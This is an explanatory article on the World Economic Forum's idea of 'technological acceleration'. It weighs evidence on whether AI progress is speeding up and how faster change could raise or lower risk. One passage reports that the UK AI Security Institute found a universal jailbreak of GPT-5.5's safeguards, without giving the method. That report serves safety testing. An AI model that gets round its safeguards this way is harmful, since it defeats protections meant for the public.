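# Technological acceleration as a structural force: ten-year forecasts of AI, other emerging technologies and risk

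## What does it mean to call technological acceleration a structural force?

Technological acceleration refers to the development paths of emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and biotechnology, and to the faster change that some analysts expect from them over the next ten years. The term comes from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, which lists it as one of four "structural forces". The other three are climate change, geostrategic shifts (changes in who holds power among states) and demographic bifurcation (the widening gap between ageing and youthful populations).

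The Forum uses "technological acceleration" more as a heading for a set of expectations than as a finding that technology is speeding up, although the phrase sounds like a finding. Anyone who wants to test the idea has to begin with that difference.

### Where the term comes from

The World Economic Forum defines a structural force as a long-term shift in how the main parts of the world system, which it calls "systemic elements", are arranged and relate to one another. Such forces can affect the "speed, spread or scope" of global risks, and they act on one another. For instance, rivalry between states pushes governments to fund new technology, which in turn shifts the balance of power between them.

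The Forum borrowed the idea mainly from *Global Trends 2040*, as it acknowledged in an endnote. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US government, published that assessment in March 2021. The Council identified four structural forces: demographics, environment, economics and technology. After consulting experts, the Forum kept three of these in altered form and replaced economics with geopolitical power.

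The Forum's definition of a structural force leaves out a requirement in the National Intelligence Council's earlier one. The Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes structural forces as conditions and trends that are "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". Demographics easily meets this requirement, because everyone who will be thirty in 2040 was already alive when the Council wrote. Technology only just meets it. The Council's analysts warn in the chapter *Structural Forces* that timelines are uncertain, that the path from basic science to a transformative application is hard to see, and that the links between a technology and its wider effects can be indirect.

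The label changed too. The Council used the label "technology" and forecast separately that the pace and impact of technological developments would probably increase. The Forum's label, "technological acceleration", already includes the forecast.

### A force and a risk

The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. A structural force is a change already under way that gives people reason to alter their rating of how bad a risk would be. The Forum says that structural forces "are not risks in and of themselves".

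AI-made disinformation shows the difference between a risk and a structural force. A fake video of a candidate, released two days before a vote, is an example of the risk that the World Economic Forum lists as "misinformation and disinformation". The pace at which the tools for making such videos improve is part of the force. Deepfakes, meaning digitally altered video, images and audio, have become easier, cheaper and more convincing to make over the past five years, according to the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Cheaper tools harm nobody by themselves, but they allow people who could not have made a fake video in 2020 to make one now.

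The Forum's glossary does not define speed, spread and scope separately. A natural reading is that speed is how soon a risk turns into an event, spread is how many people and places it reaches, and scope is how many kinds of damage it does. Phishing, an old crime that uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, illustrates spread. Criminals can now use generative AI to translate these messages accurately into minority languages, as the World Economic Forum noted in its 2024 edition, so the pool of possible victims has grown.

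The World Economic Forum has distinguished climate change as a structural force from the risks it creates. In 2024 it removed "failure to mitigate climate change" and "failure of climate-change adaptation" from its list of risks but kept extreme weather. Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the Forum, explained that climate change now counted as a structural condition rather than an individual risk, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. The distinction is less clear for technology. The Forum lists "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a risk and defines it as the negative consequences of *advances* in AI and related capabilities, so the definition of the risk includes the force. Respondents may score this item highly because they have a particular harm in mind or because they find the pace alarming, and the score does not distinguish between these reasons.

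### How the wording changed

The Forum has restated its short definition in both editions since, *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) and *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), in slightly different words each time.

| Edition | Place | What the Forum expects | Technologies named beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Box 2.1 | "significant, accelerated development over the next 10 years" for a subset of key technologies | General-purpose AI, quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces |
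| 2025 | Box 2.1, shortened | "expected significant developments over the next 10 years" | Biotechnology |
| 2026 | Running text, no box | "expected significant, accelerated changes over the next 10 years" | None |

The Forum dropped the word "accelerated" in 2025 and restored it in 2026. This may only reflect an editor shortening a box, though it is odd to treat the word that gives the force its name as optional. The loss of detail matters more. In 2024 the Forum wrote that several trajectories were possible, that quantum computing could let computing power leapfrog, and that brain-computer interfaces could blur the boundary between technology and humanity. In 2025 it replaced these speculations with pointers to its chapters on polarization and biotechnology. The 2026 text adds only that technology is driving positive transformations in many domains and that new risks are emerging, which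 is so general that hardly anyone could disagree and there is little to check.

The glossary definition stayed the same through all three editions: technological acceleration refers to developments "enabled by exponential growth in computing power and analysis", which may rapidly give rise to novel and unpredictable risks. This definition at least gives a cause. It fits AI well, but less obviously fits gene editing or geoengineering, which the Forum also counts among its frontier technologies.

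### Invention, adoption and harm

People who talk about "faster technological change" usually conflate three speeds that can differ greatly. The pace of invention is how quickly new capabilities appear, the pace of adoption is how quickly people, firms and governments take them up, and the pace of harm is how quickly damage follows.

The smartphone, one of the National Intelligence Council's examples, drew on decades of research in electronics, antennas, materials, batteries, telecommunications and user interfaces. The Covid-19 vaccines likewise arrived with unprecedented speed after decades of basic work in the health sciences. Both would have looked like sudden advances to anyone who saw only the shops or clinics, although the laboratory work behind them was long and fairly steady. The Council adds that adoption may outpace regulation and "ethical maturity". If so, harm could grow even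 when nobody invents anything new, because many people are using a technology that no authority has yet learned to supervise.

A technology can also cause harm before it is widely adopted. The World Economic Forum lists biological terrorism among the low-probability, high-impact risks of biotechnology, and a single capable group could carry out such an attack.

The deepfake case also shows that adoption is measured better than harm. The share of people who use AI tools to find information rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in the latest count that the World Economic Forum reports. The Forum's figures on harm mostly measure worry. In a Reuters Institute survey, 58% of respondents worldwide were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news, and other research found that 87% of people in the United Kingdom were concerned about deepfakes affecting elections. The Forum also lists seven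 countries, including India, Argentina and the United States, whose recent elections had to contend with fabricated content. This shows that people made and circulated fakes, but not how many votes the fakes changed. Even if the tools are improving quickly and their use doubled in about a year, the damage could be growing at the same rate, faster, or hardly at all.

### Four kinds of evidence, and some vocabulary

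Evidence about the next ten years comes mainly in four forms, and they answer different questions.

*Perception surveys* measure how serious informed people think a risk is. The World Economic Forum's latest Global Risks Perception Survey used 1,302 responses. Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum took a simple average of the ratings. The resulting severity score measures expected impact, not probability.

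In *probability panels*, participants give numerical forecasts of dated events, which someone can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts of short-term and long-term risks from 169 superforecasters and domain experts.

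*Horizon scans* are structured searches for early signs of developments that could matter later. Experts score and discuss the findings, usually producing a ranked list without probabilities or dates. The scans can turn up items nobody thought to put in a survey.

*Trend extrapolation* extends the past curve of a measurable quantity. One such quantity is the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Small differences in the assumed growth rate compound. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

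The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order. Suppose five people expect some machine in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2090. The median is 2035 and the mean is 2046, because one very late answer raises the mean. Forecasters tend to report medians for this reason, but it helps to look at the spread of answers too, since the median alone doesn't show that someone said 2090.

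A *probability forecast* gives the chance that a defined event will happen, such as 20% by the end of 2030. A single forecast is almost impossible to refute, since events with a 20% chance do happen. A large set can be tested, because about one in five of the events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

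A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. A forecaster might put the chance of some disaster at 20% if AI progress is rapid and 5% if it is not, and give rapid progress a 25% chance. The overall forecast is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05, or just under 9%. Quoting the 20% without its condition would more than double the forecaster's overall estimate. If the condition is never met, nobody can score the conditional forecast.

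A *superforecaster* is a person chosen for an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The word refers to skill at judging probabilities and does not imply expert knowledge of the subject. It is uncertain how far accuracy on short-range questions carries over to forecasts of events ten years away.

### No measure and no threshold

The main weakness of the concept is that, as the Forum has defined it, nothing could show it to be false. The definition does not specify which technologies count, what to measure about them, what earlier period to compare with, or how large a change is "significant". Technology could therefore be said to have accelerated by 2036 whether AI made spectacular progress or stalled while batteries improved.

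The glossary's mention of exponential growth leaves the meaning of "acceleration" unclear, because exponential growth speeds up in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. Computing power that doubles every two years increases by a larger amount each year, but its growth rate stays at about 41% a year.

The World Economic Forum defined two of its other structural forces, climate change and demographic bifurcation, more precisely than technological acceleration. For climate change, it named a quantity (global warming), a threshold (1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures) and a rough date for crossing it (the early to mid-2030s). For demographic bifurcation, it used a cut-off in 2025, under which a society is "super-ageing" when more than 20% of its people are over 65. The definition of technological acceleration includes no comparable measure, although an endnote to the Forum's 2024 box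 cites a 2021 paper by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee that predicts rates of improvement for technologies from patent data. The same endnote cites a magazine article headed "We're not prepared for the end of Moore's law", the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That headline is hard to reconcile with a force that supposedly depends on exponential growth in computing power.

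In its defence, the World Economic Forum never promised a theory. Zahidi writes in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions" and sets out a range of possible futures to aid prevention. A heading such as "technological acceleration" can help organise discussion without being true or false, but then nobody should cite it as evidence that technology is accelerating or that risks are moving faster as a result.

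Testing the idea would require two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is about technology, for example that the time horizon of the best AI systems, at a 50% success rate, will double at least once a year until 2030. The second is about risk and is harder to state. One version might be that the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and the first documented damage from it will shrink.

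## Is technological change in fact accelerating?

Acceleration, strictly speaking, means that the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Exponential growth does not meet this definition because its percentage growth rate is constant.

Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. A second system starts the same way, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

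| Task length reached | Months needed, steady doubling | Months needed, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 21 | 19 |
| 32 hours | 35 | 29 |
| 1,024 hours | 70 | 46 |

After almost two years the systems are only two months apart, a gap that the noise in any real measurement would hide. When the second system reaches 1,024 hours, the first is still below 100. The second system's shrinking doubling times add up to 70 months, so it would pass every finite task length before the end of its sixth year. That is impossible, so this kind of growth must slow down at some point.

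Growth can also jump once to a faster rate and then hold steady. Comparing the years before and after the jump will show acceleration, but the jump alone gives no reason to expect another. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether the record shows a single jump in the growth rate or a continuing rise.

### The evidence against a general acceleration

Economists who study research have mostly found that progress requires more and more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine, and across the US economy it halved about every 13 years.

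The usual reply is that output can keep growing even as output per researcher falls. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout because firms kept hiring. The economy-wide figure is also less reliable than the one for chips, because it relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, which changes with recessions and regulation as well as with ideas. But more hiring only explains how growth stayed steady. If a field needs ever more people just to keep its pace, acceleration would require research effort to rise even faster, and human populations cannot supply that for long.

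In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index of disruptiveness that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high when later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it made that work obsolete. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so part of the fall reflects growth in the number of ordinary papers. A more damaging objection, from Holst and colleagues (2024) in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, is that records with no listed references automatically score 1 and are more common among old papers. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains after correcting for this. While the dispute continues,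 the index is weak evidence for or against acceleration.

Productivity statistics are stronger evidence against acceleration. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US businesses grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, even though the later period had smartphones and cloud computing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on retraining and reorganising, and that statisticians do not count most of this spending as investment. Measured productivity therefore lags at first and catches up later. This may well be right, but it explains how the statistics could miss an acceleration without showing that there is one.

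All of this evidence covers the years before today's AI systems. It counts against the idea that technology was already accelerating in every field, but it doesn't show what has happened since.

### Compute, efficiency and the Epoch index

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. For leading models it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010 and fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia, a website that charts data from the research institute Epoch AI and others. Globaia also gives a nine-month doubling time, which would be only about 2.5-fold a year, so the difference between four and five deserves no weight. Developers have also learned to get more from each calculation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months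 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Multiplying fourfold growth in compute by this efficiency gain gives roughly elevenfold growth a year. That is extremely fast, but neither figure shows that the growth rate is rising, and the efficiency estimate is a single average for 2012 to 2023.

AI models' capabilities show clearer signs of acceleration. They are hard to track over many years because a standard test can't distinguish between weak models that all score near 0%, or between strong models that all score near 100%, as Epoch AI explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI therefore combines more than fifty tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty using models that took several of the tests, and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

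The best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates the trend since the first reasoning model at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

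Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up suddenly or gradually. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. On those three, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. That looks like a jump to a faster steady rate, although several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, however, so it might have missed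 a real change.

The analysis dates from April 2026, and the index has changed a good deal since. According to Globaia's figures, GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The index therefore rose about 12 points a year over the first period and 19 over the second. Comparing endpoints is crude, especially when the last one includes a sudden jump. The index's units are also arbitrary, and another equally reasonable scale could turn a straight line into a curve. A measure in meaningful units would be better.

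### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the typical time of the successful attempts (their geometric mean) becomes the task's length.
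2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length. In a simple form, the chance is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the task's length, k sets how sharply success falls off, and h is the length at which the chance is 50%. That length is the system's 50% time horizon.
4. They plot the logarithm of h for the leading systems against release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

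If k is 1, for example, a system with a 40-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour task. The horizon describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system runs, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and the doubling time was then about seven months. Later estimates give shorter doubling times for recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January, METR (2026) revised its figures to 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023.

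METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In April the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, above the 16 hours beyond which METR considered its earlier set of tasks unreliable. A 3.6-month doubling time means about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

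The drop in doubling time from seven months to about four is an acceleration by the strict definition. The further drop to 3.6 months is small enough to be noise, because the choice of tasks alone can shift the estimate by more than that. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for the years since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Whether the curves describe real work

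Only the slope of METR's time horizons, not their level, bears on acceleration. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of a working week could mean anything from about two days to more than two weeks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. METR's human testers may have been more skilled on the harder tasks, which could bend the trend, but this has not been tested.

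Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time horizon by a given factor always takes the same improvement in capability. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A system could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have needed little improvement in capability, because difficulty barely rose with task length in that range. This cannot explain the fast doubling at horizons of many hours, where difficulty rises with length in the way METR assumes.

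The larger worry is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where checking is automatic. Fast progress on such tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgment. In November, METR added some tasks that do require it, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's Hong (2026) tested six models on the institute's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met its standard for employees. These results measure the level of ability, and a model could fall short of a good employee while still improving faster every year.

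*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) does challenge the slope. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI could finish with 80% success were 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolated METR figures suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The comparison uses horizons that others inferred from Epoch's index, not METR's own measurements, and four months is a short time. Even so, this is the best evidence that progress on messy work is slower than METR's chart implies.

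### When AI does AI research

The argument that AI progress will keep accelerating rests on a feedback loop. Better models write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so researchers can try more ideas in a month. Some of those ideas improve the next model, which can take over more of the research. The loop exists, but it will speed up only if the models add research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find, a trend that Bloom and colleagues measured.

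Suppose that each doubling of AI capability multiplies total research effort, human and machine together, by 1.5, but that the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. The next doubling then takes 1.4/1.5, or 93%, of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If it needs 1.6 times as much research, it takes 107% of the time, and progress slows even though AI is doing a growing share of the work. More generally, if research effort grows as A^a and the research needed for each doubling as A^b, where A is capability, then the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b), so progress accelerates only when a is larger than b.

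Nobody has measured a and b well, but there is now some direct evidence of a speedup. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Globaia reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

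The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of pace plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

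METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports a small controlled test. Researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as their assistant, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured answer, and no group worked without an assistant. Still, it suggests that each new generation of models can save its builders more time than the last, which the loop requires.

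People still run AI development. According to Anthropic figures reproduced by Globaia, Claude led 26% of the company's model-building work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic divided this work into 378 kinds of task, and none of it was fully automated. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research.

Compute and time, among other things, could slow the loop. A laboratory that thinks of ten times as many experiments must still run them on the chips it has. And if a full training run takes three months and each depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete only four a year, however clever its researchers are. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, although its view changed several times during the assessment.

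The work that AI does not speed up also limits how much faster research can go. If coding takes half of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the pace. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, noted an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day and inferred that individual researchers there were probably more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. One reader replied that a team that can produce code easily tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Some of the extra code may also be unusable. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

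The same limit applies in other sciences. If AI helps researchers think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck. AI research is less constrained than most sciences because many of its experiments run on computers and produce a score, while biologists, for example, have to wait for cells to grow.

The record so far cannot show whether each gain in AI is speeding up the next. Scheme, a publication cited by Globaia, points out that a one-time jump in pace would fit METR's findings equally well. If today's pace at Anthropic merely holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate, while one group of forecasters expects four to five years' worth if each gain does speed up the next.

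### Beyond AI itself

If faster progress in AI is accelerating technology in general, the effect should appear in other fields, starting with mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or clinical trial, and a computer can often check it. Epoch AI also found that AI systems had begun to improve faster on measures that included mathematics tests.

Most technologies have to work outside a computer. AI may propose a new drug or battery material in an afternoon, but someone still has to make and test it, which may take as long as it did before.

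AI progress has accelerated, at least on work with checkable answers, but it is unproven that technology as a whole has done the same. The older studies show progress holding steady or slowing even as the effort behind it rose, and they end too early to show any change that began in 2024 or later. The World Economic Forum expects development to accelerate across emerging technologies, which has already happened in AI but is still a forecast for the rest. Whether that forecast proves right depends on how quickly people can test, build and approve what AI helps them invent.

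## How could faster technological change raise or lower risk?

Faster progress can raise risk by leaving people less time to deal with each new technology, or lower it by bringing protection sooner. In two chapters of its yearly reports, "AI in charge" (2024) and "AI at large" (2026), the World Economic Forum argues that faster progress can raise risk. Both chapters are largely scenario writing, and some of their causal chains have good evidence behind them while others have almost none.

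### Less time to adapt

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Regulators take years to understand and respond to a new capability, and people may suffer harm in the meantime. The same delay matters more when progress speeds up, because the technology changes more before the law takes effect. If a law takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement, the time horizon of AI systems would grow about 35-fold in that period at the old doubling time of seven months, but about 1,000-fold at METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

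In "AI at large", the World Economic Forum describes a scenario in which AI approaching general intelligence could leave months rather than years to adapt schools, retraining and social protection. Slow adaptation is well documented. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST issued standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers, but the Forum cites an estimate that only about 5% of organisations have such protection. Arguably easier technology changes have taken a decade or more.

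Safety testing can fall behind too. The UK's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The case shows that a powerful model can reach the public before outside experts have checked its final safeguards, though it does not prove that haste was to blame.

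Slower progress might also give clearer warnings. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says he thinks that if AI improves gradually, people will see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. He thinks this could help the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nobody can test that in advance, and governments have ignored visible dangers before.

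### Dangerous capability in more hands

If AI supplies expertise that used to take years of training, more people can attempt mass destruction, including small groups without a large state's resources, and a few of them may want to. The World Economic Forum noted in 2024 that generative AI is effectively available to anyone with internet access, whereas quantum computing and geoengineering are much harder to obtain.

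There is evidence that some groups have the motive. The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, although this rate is a guess. There is less evidence that small groups have the means. The World Economic Forum writes that they may "eventually" wield power once reserved for superpowers, but neither of its AI chapters gives an example.

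New techniques are often difficult to use at first. For example, a dangerous biological method might work only in specialised laboratories for the first few years, and those laboratories could screen their staff. If AI made the method easy within months, there would be little time to set up other controls.

### Concentration of supply and power

A few companies and countries dominate the AI supply chain, and faster progress could widen their lead. Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead of another when the leader's AI begins to improve itself, and the leader makes five years' worth of progress in the next twelve months. The other laboratory, still advancing at the old pace, would only reach the point where the leader began to speed up, leaving it five years behind at that pace. Ord expects such a gap to increase the pressure to race and to concentrate power.

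The concentration of supply is well documented, and use is also uneven. The World Economic Forum reports that 27% of working-age people in North America have adopted AI, compared with 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa. It is much less certain that a technical lead would turn into lasting political power, because rivals can copy methods, buy access or withhold minerals and equipment that the leader needs.

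Concentration can also reduce risk. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis, so that individuals need not own the machines. But keeping dangerous tools away from small groups may mean giving more power to large ones. In AI, for example, the World Economic Forum noted in 2024 that a licensing system might improve oversight while protecting the largest companies from competition.

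### Combined technologies and linked failures

Technologies amplify one another when each removes a different obstacle to the same result. An attack might require a design, the right materials and a way to release them, with a 10% chance of success at each step. The overall chance of success would be 0.1%. If AI raised the chance of a good design to 50%, the overall chance would rise fivefold. If cheaper laboratory equipment then raised the chance of getting the materials to 50%, the overall chance would reach 2.5%, 25 times the original figure. But if the attackers had no means of release, the overall chance would be zero, however much the other technologies improved.

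The World Economic Forum expects AI to interact with quantum computing and synthetic biology in this way. In 2026 it added that AI was already speeding up work towards a quantum computer that could break current encryption, but did not say by how much.

Failures can spread when many organisations depend on the same component. Rapid adoption makes this worse, because people may install a product in thousands of places before anyone finds its flaws. In 2024 a group of "ethical hackers", who look for weaknesses in order to report them, drew attention to flaws that could have compromised four million solar energy systems in 150 countries, though apparently no damage resulted. In April 2025 an attack made the Bremanger dam in Norway release water, according to the World Economic Forum, but the damage was confined to that dam.

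The Forum's AI chapters also describe much longer chains. The 2024 chapter describes how a fault at one cloud provider could paralyse critical infrastructure. The 2026 chapter describes how lost jobs could lead to extremism, and the resulting unrest to surveillance and authoritarian rule. Each step is believable, but a chain of five steps, each with a 70% chance, has only about a 17% chance of being completed.

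### Military decisions at machine speed

An army that lets software identify threats can respond faster than one that waits for people to check. Its rivals then have a reason to adopt such software before testing it properly. The World Economic Forum describes a scenario in which an automated warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, the other side's AI reacts, and the crisis escalates in seconds, when it would once have taken hours or days.

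Parts of the accidental-war scenario have already happened, though the war itself remains hypothetical. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use AI for intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber warfare, and some countries have begun to use AI tools to manage nuclear stockpiles and in parts of nuclear command. Governments have not agreed on limits. In 2023 China, India and Russia were among the states that abstained from or voted against a draft United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons.

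New technology could also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if people remain in charge. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a surprise attack because neither side could expect to destroy the other's whole fleet at once. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track. Each side might have feared losing its weapons unless it fired first. The World Economic Forum lists submarine detection among the possible uses of quantum sensors.

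### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

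In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives, including in a few cases a wish to destroy. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as global GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways it could happen.

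| Type | Cause | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
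| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

The last type has some historical basis. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is very hard to test because humanity's survival so far is consistent with either an urn that has no black balls or one that has several nobody has drawn yet.

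The hypothesis does not by itself favour slower progress. Faster progress would bring a catastrophic technology sooner, but it doesn't determine whether such a technology is possible. Slowing down would help if the world's ability to cope improves with time rather than with technology, because institutions would then be better prepared when the technology arrived. Bostrom's general solution is much stronger global governance and preventive policing, up to constant monitoring of everyone, which would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which are serious because a government with that power could make itself impossible to remove.

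### The case for going faster

New technology can also produce vaccines, detect outbreaks early and make societies rich enough to pay for safety, so delaying it can do harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work) quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

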